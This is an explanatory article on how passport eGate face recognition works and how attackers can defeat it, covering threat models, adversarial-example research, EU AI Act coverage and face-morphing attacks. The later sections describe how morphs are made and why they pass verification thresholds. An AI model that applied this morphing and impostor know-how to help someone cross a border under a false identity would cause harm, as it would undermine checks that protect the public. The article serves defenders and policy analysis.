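# Deceiving face recognition at passport gates: attacks, threat models and defences

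## How a passport gate checks a face

An automated passport gate, or eGate, is a barrier at a border that lets travellers through without an officer examining each passport. The traveller puts an electronic passport on a reader and looks into a camera, and software compares the camera's image of their face with the photo on the passport's chip. If the two match and no other check finds a problem, the gate opens. Banks run a similar check when a new customer uses a phone to photograph an identity document and then their own face.

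Some people benefit when the check gives the wrong answer. Someone barred from a country may want to enter on another person's passport, and a fugitive may want a watchlist search to miss them. These people can choose what they show the camera, and some also chose the passport photo years earlier. Following an ordinary traveller with an eight-year-old passport through a gate helps show where these choices matter.

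### The chip and its signature

The traveller lays her passport on the reader. The *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), compiled by the EU's border agency, Frontex, for the countries that build and run gates, divide the next steps into optical checks, reading the chip, and verifying the chip's contents. The reader photographs the data page in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light and checks that the page responds as a real one should. It also reads the two lines of machine-readable text at the foot of the page and uses them to derive the key that opens the chip. The chip then releases her personal details and her face image, which serves as the reference photo.

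A digital signature protects this data. When a state makes a passport, it runs each file on the chip through a function that produces a short digest. Changing even one pixel of the photo would change the digest. The state then signs the list of digests with a secret key. The gate recomputes the digests, checks the signature with the matching public key, and traces that key back to a certificate from the issuing country, which must be in date and not revoked. This procedure is called passive authentication. ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency that sets the passport standard, explains in its *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements* that passing this check confirms that the proper authority saved the information and that nobody has tampered with it.

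A copy of the whole chip, signature included, would pass the signature check because the copied data is unaltered. ICAO lets issuing states add a defence against cloning but does not require it. A clone carries the original holder's face, so whoever uses it still has to pass the face comparison.

The other gap is that the signature covers whatever photo the state accepted. If an applicant submitted a doctored photo and the passport office accepted it, the state signed that photo, and every gate will find the signature valid. Christoph Busch (2026), in *EINSTEIN Project*, a lecture on checking passport images, ties border security to ICAO's principle of "one individual - one passport". A morph, which is one photo blended from the faces of two or more people, breaks this principle without changing any of the signed data.

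### From two photos to one score

The camera now takes the probe photo. Frontex asks for at least 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes and a camera that can handle people between 140 and 200 cm tall. Software finds the face in the frame, crops it, and rotates it so the eyes are level. It may also rate several frames and pass on the best one for comparison. If the comparison fails, the gate tries again until a time limit runs out. Retries help honest travellers who looked away, but they also give an impostor more tries, so a false match can be more likely over a whole visit than in one comparison. Frontex also recommends a way to detect fakes, because a person may show the camera a printed photo or a mask.

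A recognition model turns each of the two photos into an embedding, a list of numbers. The model is a neural network trained on photos of many people until two photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. ArcFace, a well-known model of this kind, produces 512 numbers per face, as Busch notes. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes, and the numbers are meaningful only when whole lists are compared.

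A common measure of similarity treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. To calculate it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The gate accepts the traveller if her score reaches the threshold. This one-to-one comparison, which tests whether a person is who they claim to be, is called verification.

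The face comparison checks only whether the probe photo's embedding is close enough to the reference photo's embedding. If it is, the probe photo passes, regardless of why the embeddings are close.

Frontex also recommends comparing the chip photo with the photo printed on the data page, to catch forgers who have replaced the printed picture. This comparison works less well because the security printing over the picture interferes with the recogniser, and Frontex warns that the comparison may wrongly fail about 10% of genuine passports. A failure therefore prompts an officer to take a closer look.

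### Where to put the threshold

A gate can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. The table shows how both rates depend on the threshold, using invented scores that are much closer together than a good system's would be.

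| Comparison | Score | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, photo 1 year old | 0.88 | accept | accept | accept |
| Same person, photo 5 years old | 0.71 | accept | accept | accept |
| Same person, photo 9 years old | 0.58 | accept | accept | **wrong reject** |
| Same person, photo 9 years old, bad light | 0.44 | accept | **wrong reject** | **wrong reject** |
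| Two siblings | 0.54 | **wrong accept** | **wrong accept** | reject |
| Two strangers who look alike | 0.41 | **wrong accept** | reject | reject |
| Two strangers of similar age | 0.27 | reject | reject | reject |
| Two strangers, no resemblance | 0.08 | reject | reject | reject |
| False match rate | | 2 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 0 in 4 |
| False non-match rate | | 0 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 in 4 |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, but a better model or better photos can lower both by separating the two groups of scores more clearly.

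Authorities usually fix the false match rate first, then limit how many honest travellers the gate may turn away at that setting. In 2015, Frontex set the false match rate at 0.1% or less and the false non-match rate at no more than 5%, calling them the false accept and false reject rates. EU law is stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires a false non-match rate for faces below 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%. That decision governs the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of short-stay visitors from outside the Union, so it does not bind every eGate in Europe.

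A false match rate of 0.05% means that a gate would accept about 5 of every 10,000 people who present somebody else's passport, not 5 of every 10,000 travellers. The false non-match rate applies to everyone else. *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that more than 58 million travellers used the UK's gates in 2019, according to their supplier, Vision-Box. At that volume, a false non-match rate of 5% would send about 2.9 million honest people to an officer, and a rate of 1% about 580,000. The resulting queues put pressure on operators every day.

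How operators measure the false match rate matters more for deception. Frontex tells them not to rely on the supplier's figures or standard settings, and describes how to measure the rate at a working gate. The system briefly keeps the reference photos of the last ten travellers and compares each new arrival's live face with them. Any match is false, since these are different people. Frontex wants at least 30,000 comparisons, which at a true rate of 0.1% would produce around 30 false matches, just about enough to estimate the rate.

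But none of the ten people ahead in the queue picked a passport because its photo looked like the new arrival. Under Frontex's definition, the rate "normally assumes passive impostor attempts", meaning attempts by people who make no effort to resemble the holder. Someone who does make an effort, or who can choose among many passports, has a better chance than 1 in 1,000 of being matched, but the official rate does not measure how much better.

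The Commission acknowledges a related limitation in the Entry/Exit System. The false non-match rate is estimated from comparisons assumed to be genuine, but impostors cannot be ruled out with absolute certainty. An impostor who got through would be counted as a correctly recognised traveller.

Much of the public evidence on accuracy comes from laboratory tests, which run an algorithm on existing photos. *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a report by the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, eu-LISA, distinguishes these from tests of a whole system at the place where it is used. It reports that European authorities rely mainly on laboratory tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

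### Ten years on one photo

Adult passports in many countries last ten years, and the reference photo stays the same while the holder's face changes. People gain and lose weight, grow beards, go grey and have surgery. The score between a person's old photo and their present face tends to fall as the photo ages, but the gate still has to let that person through in the ninth year. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used police photos spanning 17 years so that testers could measure the effect of ageing. The UK government's advice to travellers, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, also lists changed appearance among the reasons for a refusal.

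A passport gate has to accept holders whose faces have changed noticeably since their photos were taken, so its operator sets the threshold low enough to admit them. That threshold also admits anyone else whose face matches the photo about as well as an aged holder's would. In the table, the threshold that admits the holder with a nine-year-old photo also admits the sibling.

Better models ease this trade-off, but they can also accept people on much less of the face than most travellers would expect. During the pandemic, UK gates reportedly admitted passengers wearing face masks. The Independent Chief Inspector explained that newer algorithms can reach the threshold from the area around the eyes alone. The Home Office said it had found nobody whom the gates had admitted in error.

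### Watchlists and the officer

Our traveller's face has matched, and the gate also searches watchlists of people the authorities want to stop or monitor. It can search by the name and document number in the passport, but this finds only people who travel under their own identity. It can instead search by face, comparing the probe photo with every photo on the list. This one-to-many search is called identification, or a 1:N check.

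In the UK, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, the gates check the document, the face, the watchlists and the "liveness" of the person at the camera, and they open only if the passenger passes every test. Anyone who fails goes to an officer, and *A re-inspection of ePassport gates May 2023* describes a "referrals officer" who deals with these passengers face to face. Most fail for ordinary reasons, such as a damaged chip, a hat, a missing travel permission or a passport still in its cover. If a gate wrongly rejects close to 5% of honest travellers, nearly everyone referred after a failed face comparison is honest. The officer must then pick out the rare impostor from among them, and can also misjudge a face.

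### Impostors and concealers

Busch divides attackers by the result they want from the comparison. An impostor wants to be recognised as someone else, which requires a false match, and might find a look-alike's passport or wear a mask of the passport's holder. A concealer wants to avoid being recognised as themselves, which requires a false non-match, and might turn away from the standard pose or try to stop the software from finding a face.

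Concealment achieves little against the 1:1 check at an ordinary gate, because a failed match keeps the gate shut and brings in an officer. It is more useful against a watchlist search, where the attacker wants to avoid a match. A stricter match threshold stops more impostors but also misses more people who are concealing their identity. Operators can reduce this conflict by using separate thresholds for verification and for the watchlist search. One person may attempt both impersonation and concealment, as when a wanted man borrows his cousin's passport to pass the 1:1 check as his cousin and hide from a search on his own name.

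### Gates and walk-through lanes in late 2026

The UK installed its first gates in 2008, at Manchester and Stansted. It had 263 in February 2021 and more than 290 in July 2026. That month the government announced that younger children could use them, in *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates*. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection has made more than a billion face scans of people entering and leaving the country, according to Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics move beyond traveler passport checks in UK, India*.

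Some places are doing away with the gate. Dubai has a corridor that checks up to ten people at once as they walk through, and it handled 745,188 passengers in the first eight months of 2026 (Liang, 2026, *SITA launches walk-through biometric border processing system*). SITA, an aviation technology company, launched a similar lane in September but was still looking for governments to pilot it. The US agency is testing walk-through recognition at a land crossing in Texas (Burt, 2026, *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all*).

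The UK is keeping its eGates but removing the passport from the check. East Midlands Airport began letting British passengers through by face alone on 6 October 2026, and every other UK airport with eGates is due to follow by early 2027, LBC reported in *UK airports to allow passengers through e-gates without showing passport*. Airlines send lists of the day's passengers, and the gate compares each arriving passenger's face with the passport photos of everyone listed. Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, called this "a one in tens of thousands check" in UKNIP's *Brits to use facial recognition instead of scanning passports*.

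Every photo in the gallery adds a chance of a false match. Suppose the gallery holds 20,000 photos and the gate keeps the 0.05% false match rate that the EU allows for verification. A stranger who is not on the list would then match ten photos on average. To limit such strangers to one false match in every 1,000 searches, the rate for each comparison would have to be about 1 in 20 million. The threshold must therefore be far stricter than at a 1:1 gate, which makes the system more likely to miss matches with old photos. For the Entry/Exit System, the Commission set identification targets for fingerprints alone and for fingerprints combined with a face, but none for a face alone.

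Busch classes the 1:1 check as two-factor, because the traveller needs both the document and the face, and the 1:N check as single-factor. At the British gates, a passenger whose face the system cannot match scans the passport as before, and goes to an officer if that fails too.

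## Why checks that people want to defeat need a threat model

A gate's published false match rate describes people who make no effort to pass as the passport's holder. Some of the people a gate is there to stop will make that effort. Security engineers prepare for them by writing a threat model, a stated account of who would attack a system, for what gain, and with what knowledge, access and means. The case for writing one does not depend on any particular trick. It runs as follows:

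1. Published error rates are averages over faces and photos that nobody chose in order to cause an error.
2. An attacker chooses some or all of what the system sees.
3. An average over unchosen inputs puts no ceiling on how often a chosen input will succeed.
4. So wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer, the system's owner must assess it against that person, because the published rates cannot stand in for that assessment.

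Neither Frontex's test at a working gate nor laboratory tests on existing photos involve an attacker. An attacker may choose the passport, their appearance and, where a passport office accepts photos that applicants supply, the reference photo.

The argument for a threat model depends mostly on the claim that a low average error rate doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed. Suppose a recogniser wrongly matches one pair of faces in every thousand. Someone who presents a pair at random succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but someone who has found a pair that matches can succeed almost every time. The error rate doesn't measure how easy such pairs are to find. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial data set on which an attacker could reliably find a model's errors even when the model made fewer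 than one error in 100 million ordinary cases. Nobody had shown an equally tight relation between error rate and ease of attack for photographs, so the result proves only that errors this rare can still be easy to find.

Even an attacker with no technical skill benefits from having many stolen passports to choose from. If each of 1,000 passports has an independent 0.1% chance of a false match with the attacker's face, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The attacker still has to work out which one, but can use resemblance as a guide.

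### Ten attackers among a million travellers

Suppose a million people use a set of gates and ten of them are impostors. The gates have a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 1%. The impostors might each carry a passport stolen at random, or they might each have a method that works 90% of the time. The 90% is an assumed figure, used to show how much the two cases differ.

| | Random stolen passport | Method that works 90% of the time |
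|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that each gets in | 0.1% | 90% |
| Expected wrongful entries | 0.01 | 9 |
| Published false match rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Honest travellers wrongly refused | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |

For every hundred million travellers, the operator can expect one wrongful entry with random passports and 900 with the better method, although the published rate is the same in both cases.

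Counting every wrong decision at the gates would hardly help, even if the operator could spot the nine impostors. They would raise the total from about 10,000 to about 10,009, and the total normally varies by far more than that between one group of a million travellers and the next.

Raising the threshold until the false match rate falls to 0.05% would halve the expected number of entries with random passports. It might stop almost none of the other nine if their method produces scores well above the threshold.

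### Goal, knowledge, actions, order and repetition

Gilmer and colleagues make "someone might cheat" testable by treating an attack as a game between attacker and defender and asking what its rules are. They use "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, so the term covers a rubber mask as well as a computed pattern. They point out that people also fall for disguises and camouflage.

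The attacker may need a specific error or just any error. An impostor at a gate needs a specific one, while a concealer facing a watchlist search needs only a result that does not identify them. The attacker's knowledge can range from the white-box setting, with complete access to the model and its training data, to the black-box setting, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results, perhaps a limited number of times.

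What the attacker may submit matters most for a face check. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations:

- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, provided its content survives. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and only want to see the fight.
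- The attacker may submit anything that would not arouse a human's suspicion. This applies to a group of people banned from a building, who can wear any disguise that the guards take for an ordinary uncovered face.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code.
- The attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief alone with a stolen phone that unlocks by face.

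The remaining rules concern timing. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train against them, whereas an attacker who goes second can study the defence and design around it. If the game repeats, both sides can learn from earlier rounds.

### A threat model for a gate

Filled in for a passport gate, these headings describe at least three different opponents.

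| | Impostor with a stolen passport | Impostor helped by the passport's holder | Concealer facing a face watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Entry under a clean name | Entry under a clean name, on a passport nobody has reported | Entry without an alert |
| Goal | Match one existing photo | Match a photo that the helper may be able to influence | Match the passport but no photo on the list |
| Knowledge | Sees the photo; probably does not know the model or threshold | The same, plus what the passport office accepted | May not know which photo the list holds |
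| Permitted actions | Choose among available passports; change own appearance | Also choose the helper, and sometimes the reference photo | Change own appearance, within what the passport check tolerates |
| Who moves first | The gate | The applicant on the photo; the gate on the live check | The gate |
| Repetition | Costly, since a refusal leads to an officer | Costly for one person, cheaper for a network | Costly, since an alert may mean arrest |

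A threat model can easily leave out the willing accomplice, because people tend to think of the passport's holder as a victim. Someone whose passport has been stolen will usually report it, and the gate can then find its number on a list of stolen passports. An accomplice has no reason to report anything. They can also go to the passport office in person, show a genuine birth certificate and answer every question truthfully. When an accomplice hands over their passport, only the face comparison can stop the impostor, and the two may have chosen each other because they look alike.

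The defender moves first at the gate's camera, but the attacker moves first with the reference photo. The gate is already installed, so an attacker can watch it at work for months before trying anything. An applicant who submits a doctored reference photo cannot change it afterwards. A doctored photo from 2026 may still be in use in 2035, and any improvement in detection software during those years could expose it. This favours the defender, provided somebody rechecks old photos.

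A single impostor has few chances to learn, because an officer steps in when a comparison fails. But a smuggling network can spread its attempts over many people and airports. It may also need only one member to get through, as with the banned group that Gilmer and colleagues describe, in which case it can send whoever has the best chance.

Staff also affect what an attacker can do. At a gate with an officer watching, the attacker must look unremarkable. Nobody is watching when a bank customer photographs their own face at home, so the bank faces an attacker closer to the thief with the stolen phone. A test showing that a system resists masks at a supervised gate therefore does not show that it would resist them on a phone.

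### Changes too small to see

Much of the research on fooling image recognition assumes a threat model that fits few real crimes. In the usual set-up, the attacker receives a random image, may change its pixels by no more than a small fixed amount, and wins if the model then misclassifies it. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could see, and found no convincing case. One popular example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that mislead a self-driving car, but they pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

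Gilmer and colleagues made the same point about face recognition. In one research scenario, an attacker wears printed spectacle frames to impersonate a particular person at a checkpoint. They argue that if there is also a guard, the attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that convinces both the guard and the machine.

One experiment showed how a defence can fail when an attacker ignores the rules it was tested under. The best defence of the time for images of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes, but it failed completely when the researchers altered only the background and left the digit perfectly legible. Drawing one line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model.

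*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry professionals, who rated visible but easy attacks as a greater threat to commercial face recognition than sophisticated invisible ones. The paper also introduces a visible, easy attack, so the researchers had some stake in the answer.

These objections apply to only one threat model. The incentive argument still holds because it applies to any input that serves the attacker's purpose, and Gilmer and colleagues ask for better threat models drawn from real systems. The passport photo shows why the details of a threat model matter. An official compares the photo with the applicant, so it must pass as a natural picture of that person. But the official has never seen an unaltered version, so the alteration can be large as long as the result looks normal.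 A defence built only against invisible changes would be designed for the wrong attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also warn against defences that make ordinary performance worse. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing about the input and hopes the model gets it wrong anyway. An impostor who uses a random stolen passport is doing this. If a defence against more sophisticated attacks raises the false match rate, such impostors are more likely to get through.

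### The cheapest way in

A more practical objection is that real attackers do not use this research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial machine learning a low priority. Many published attacks depend on computing a gradient, which is a calculation of how each small change to an input would change the model's output.

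When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example in this technical sense. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small set of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

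Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the winners were the last to submit a solution, and the third-placed team was the first. Counting only queries would miss the hours people worked, which may be the greater burden. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

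The finding about gradients has held up in at least one neighbouring field, network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

A lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence about borders than about email. A phishing page that gets past a filter may still come to light when a victim complains, but an impostor who passes a gate leaves a record of a successful match. Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation, for example. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

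If they are right, a threat model should begin with the easy routes. At a gate, these include a look-alike's passport, a cousin willing to help, or a crossing that has no gates. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly want threat models that cover the whole system and account for what each attack and defence costs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also object that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is one part of a longer process.

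Criminals have defeated face checks without using gradient-based attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. The fraudsters stole photos of other people, used deepfakes to imitate a live person's responses, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues note that registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better safeguard than a stronger face recogniser.

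Raff and colleagues expect that as an organisation closes off the ordinary ways in, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. So far, attackers have been held back by not knowing enough about the model. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who knew everything about a model succeeded every time, while attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. A success rate of a third would still be serious at a border, where impostors are expected to get through one time in a thousand.

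### How much effort a gate deserves

Almost every system has somebody who gains from its mistakes. Spammers gain from a poor spam filter, and weak borrowers gain from an inaccurate credit model. Gilmer and colleagues even collected examples of people who fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs, apparently for fun. Nobody could afford a full security assessment for all these systems, so if the incentive argument required one, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

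Raff and colleagues report that training a model to resist attacks can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and that the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They conclude that most companies should not build such models, and they provide a way to calculate when doing so would be worthwhile.

Let *p* be the share of decisions that involve an attack, *A* the accuracy of the ordinary model when there is no attack, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. Suppose every attack beats the ordinary model, while attacks on the resistant model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack does as much harm as any other error, and we ignore training costs, the two models perform equally well when *z* = *A* × *p*. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of decisions involve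 an attack, the resistant model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it becomes the worse choice.

A gate has far fewer attacks than that. With ten impostors in a million travellers and an accuracy of 99%, the same formula allows a defence to reduce accuracy by only about 0.001 percentage points, or ten extra errors per million travellers. By that formula, hardly any defence would be worth having.

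But a successful attack at a gate plainly does more harm than an ordinary error, since an honest traveller whom the gate refuses loses only a few minutes with an officer. If an attack does *r* times as much harm, solving Raff and colleagues' equation gives an acceptable loss of *z* = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*). If a wrongful entry is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the acceptable loss rises to about 0.98 percentage points, which would mean sending about 9,800 more people per million to an officer.

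The number of delays worth accepting depends almost entirely on how much harm a wrongful entry would do, which engineers cannot determine from test results. Someone intending to work without a visa and someone intending to plant a bomb may use the same method at the same gate, so the authority has to decide what it is trying to prevent before it can set that number.

The share of attacks is uncertain too. In one comparison by Gilmer and colleagues, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow comments that it is usually too optimistic to assume no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. Raff and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample of decisions to estimate an upper limit on the share. The sample has to be very large if attacks are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one traveller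 in 100,000 is an impostor, officers would have to recheck about 300,000 admitted travellers and find no impostors, and they would have to be sure of recognising any who were there.

The share of impostors, *p*, also changes. The formula treats it as fixed, but people hear about methods that work, so a gate that impostors can pass nine times out of ten will attract more of them.

Threat models are still worth making if the effort is scaled to the stakes. A hot-dog app needs only a minute's thought. Raff and colleagues say that governments and banks in particular should take these attacks seriously, because their opponents have large resources or stand to gain a great deal. They recommend that such organisations list the plausible attacks on each model, strengthen the models at highest risk, and change the surrounding process wherever this is cheaper. Border agencies clearly belong in this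 group, as do many banks that open accounts by phone.

### What EU law requires

The EU has written a version of the incentive argument into law. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that governs AI systems according to their risk, requires in Article 15 that high-risk systems be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must protect them against outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err and against tampering with the training data. In HSToday, researchers at the security company McAfee, who misled a mock passport check with a computed photo, had called for a standard to measure how well systems withstand such images.

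However, Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and the ordinary passport gate is probably not one. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place a border gate outside the high-risk category if it only compares a traveller's face with the photo on their passport chip, but inside it if the gate also compares the face with a criminal database.

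The same exclusion covers unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank account. The European Commission explains it by citing a recital of the Act, which states that verification is likely to have only a minor impact on people's fundamental rights compared with systems that can scan crowds without their involvement. That is a reasonable way to rank dangers to the people being checked, but it leaves out the danger from people who defeat the check. A system can therefore have highly motivated attackers without being covered by the article on attacks.

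Another entry in Annex III covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people in migration and border control, but it exempts the verification of travel documents. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, this exemption includes software that looks for morphs. A separate entry makes such software high-risk when an authority uses it to examine an application for a visa, a residence permit or asylum. The same detector can therefore be subject to Article 15 at a consulate and exempt at an airport. A passport office checking its own citizens' photos appears to fall under neither entry, although a morph would get its official signature there.

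Adding a face watchlist to a gate may bring the whole gate under Article 15. The draft guidelines count live face recognition at border crossings as high-risk when it compares travellers with stored records and returns identity hits. They also treat several AI components as one system if together they influence a decision about a person. Article 15 would not cover a gate that searches a watchlist only by name and document number. If an EU airport copied Britain's passport-free gates, they would probably be covered, because they identify a passenger from a gallery.

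The draft guidelines are not entirely consistent about what makes identification "remote". They treat a terrorism watchlist check at a fenced public event as not remote, because a visitor who steps up to the camera is taking an active part. A traveller who steps up to a border gate does much the same, yet the draft classes the criminal-database search there as remote. The difference may not matter in practice for gates because of the entry on border control. The text could still change. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 with no timetable for adoption, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

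An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 left the core requirements unchanged but postponed them for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate rule, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Their high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A border agency that already searches a watchlist by face and does not change the system's design may therefore have until August 2030 to meet Article 15.

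## Morphed passport photos

If the passport office accepts photos from applicants, an impostor and a willing helper can submit a morph, one photo blended from both their faces, and the office will put it in a genuine passport. Both look enough like the photo for the helper to apply for the passport and the impostor to travel on it, so they do not have to rely on looking like each other.

*Morphing Attack Detection (MAD)*, the project page of Christoph Busch's research group, traces the idea to a 2004 conference talk by Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham. By 2009, a draft international standard on biometric security mentioned planting morphed facial images in a reference database. The first demonstration against face recognition followed in 2014.

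### Averaging two faces

The older way to make a morph works directly on the two photos. Software or a person first marks matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, express the rest as weighted averages. If a point lies at position *u* in photo A and at *v* in photo B, the morph places it at

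*r* = (1 − α)*u* + α*v*

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is B's share of the result. With equal shares, a corner of the mouth at (100, 200) in A and (110, 206) in B ends up at (105, 203). The software stretches both photos until all their marked points sit at these new positions. It then averages the colours pixel by pixel with the same formula, so a spot on the cheek with a brightness of 180 in A and 140 in B gets a brightness of 160.

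Without the stretching, the result would look like a double exposure. Even with it, hair and ears often show faint double edges, because the marked points usually cover only the face. These flaws can reveal a morph to an alert official or detection software.

The two faces need not contribute equally to a morph. A morph that leans towards the applicant is more likely to satisfy the official who compares the photo with the applicant, but it resembles the other person less. Ferrara and Franco show one that looks almost identical to the applicant, so an official may see nothing odd, yet contains enough of the second face to fool commercial recognisers.

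Newer methods use a generative model, a neural network that can generate realistic faces. The network converts each photo into a list of numbers, software averages the two lists, and the network generates a face from the average. Because the result is a single new face, it doesn't have the double edges. Ferrara and Franco report that the first morphs of this kind measured only 64 by 64 pixels, while passport standards require at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Later versions reached 1,024 by 1,024. For some years, though, the older method better preserved the likeness to both people.

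### Halfway between two embeddings

A gate compares embeddings, so whether a morph passes depends on where its embedding lies. In a simplified example where embeddings have only two numbers, person A is at (1, 0) and person B is at (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, roughly what a good recogniser gives two strangers. A morph whose embedding lay midway between them would point in the direction (1, 1), a vector with a length of about 1.41. Its cosine similarity with A would be (1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (1 × 1.41), or 0.71, and the same with B. That is above all three thresholds in the earlier table of invented scores (0.35, 0.50 and 0.65), so both people would get through.

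Thresholds can be this low because pairs of strangers get such low scores. If strangers' embeddings pointed in random directions in a 512-dimensional space, fewer than one pair in a thousand would score above 0.14. Embeddings of real faces are less evenly spread, so real thresholds have to be higher, but they can still be well below 0.71.

Morphs of people who resemble each other score higher still. If A and B have a cosine similarity of *s*, the midway vector scores √((1 + *s*)/2) with each of them, so a pair with a similarity of 0.3 gets 0.81. Adding more people lowers the score. A vector midway between three strangers scores 0.58 with each, and one midway between ten strangers scores only 0.32. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST guidance for agencies that handle passport photos, Ngan and Grother (2025) treat the two-person morph as the most important case. They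 expect it to work best when either person could plausibly claim that the photo shows them alone, which usually means two people of the same sex and of similar age and race.

Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2019), in *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, give an example with real faces and a commercial recogniser. Two people scored 0.03 when compared with each other, but photos of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 when compared with their morph. The threshold was 0.5, the product's default, which corresponds to a false match rate of 0.1%. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, and the product may not use cosine similarity, but the pattern is the same as in the toy example.

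Real morphs only approximate the midway vector, because the recogniser's calculations are not linear and so averaging two photos does not average their embeddings. The embedding of a half-and-half photo may lie closer to one person's embedding than the other's, or off to the side of both. There may be no photo whose embedding is exactly midway.

The traveller's face also varies from one photo to the next. Suppose a new photo of A scores 0.8 against the photo of A used in the morph, and the difference between the two photos is unrelated to B. The new photo would then score 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57, against the midway vector, which passes at a threshold of 0.50 but fails at 0.65. In this simple model, each person's score against the shared photo is a little under 30% lower than it would be against a photo of their own.

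Because of that loss, a threshold just above 0.71 would stop every midway morph of two strangers. It would also reject two honest travellers from the earlier table, the one with a five-year-old photo, who scored 0.71, and the one with a nine-year-old photo, who scored 0.58. An operator cannot tell from the score alone whether a photo is several years out of date or a morph with another person.

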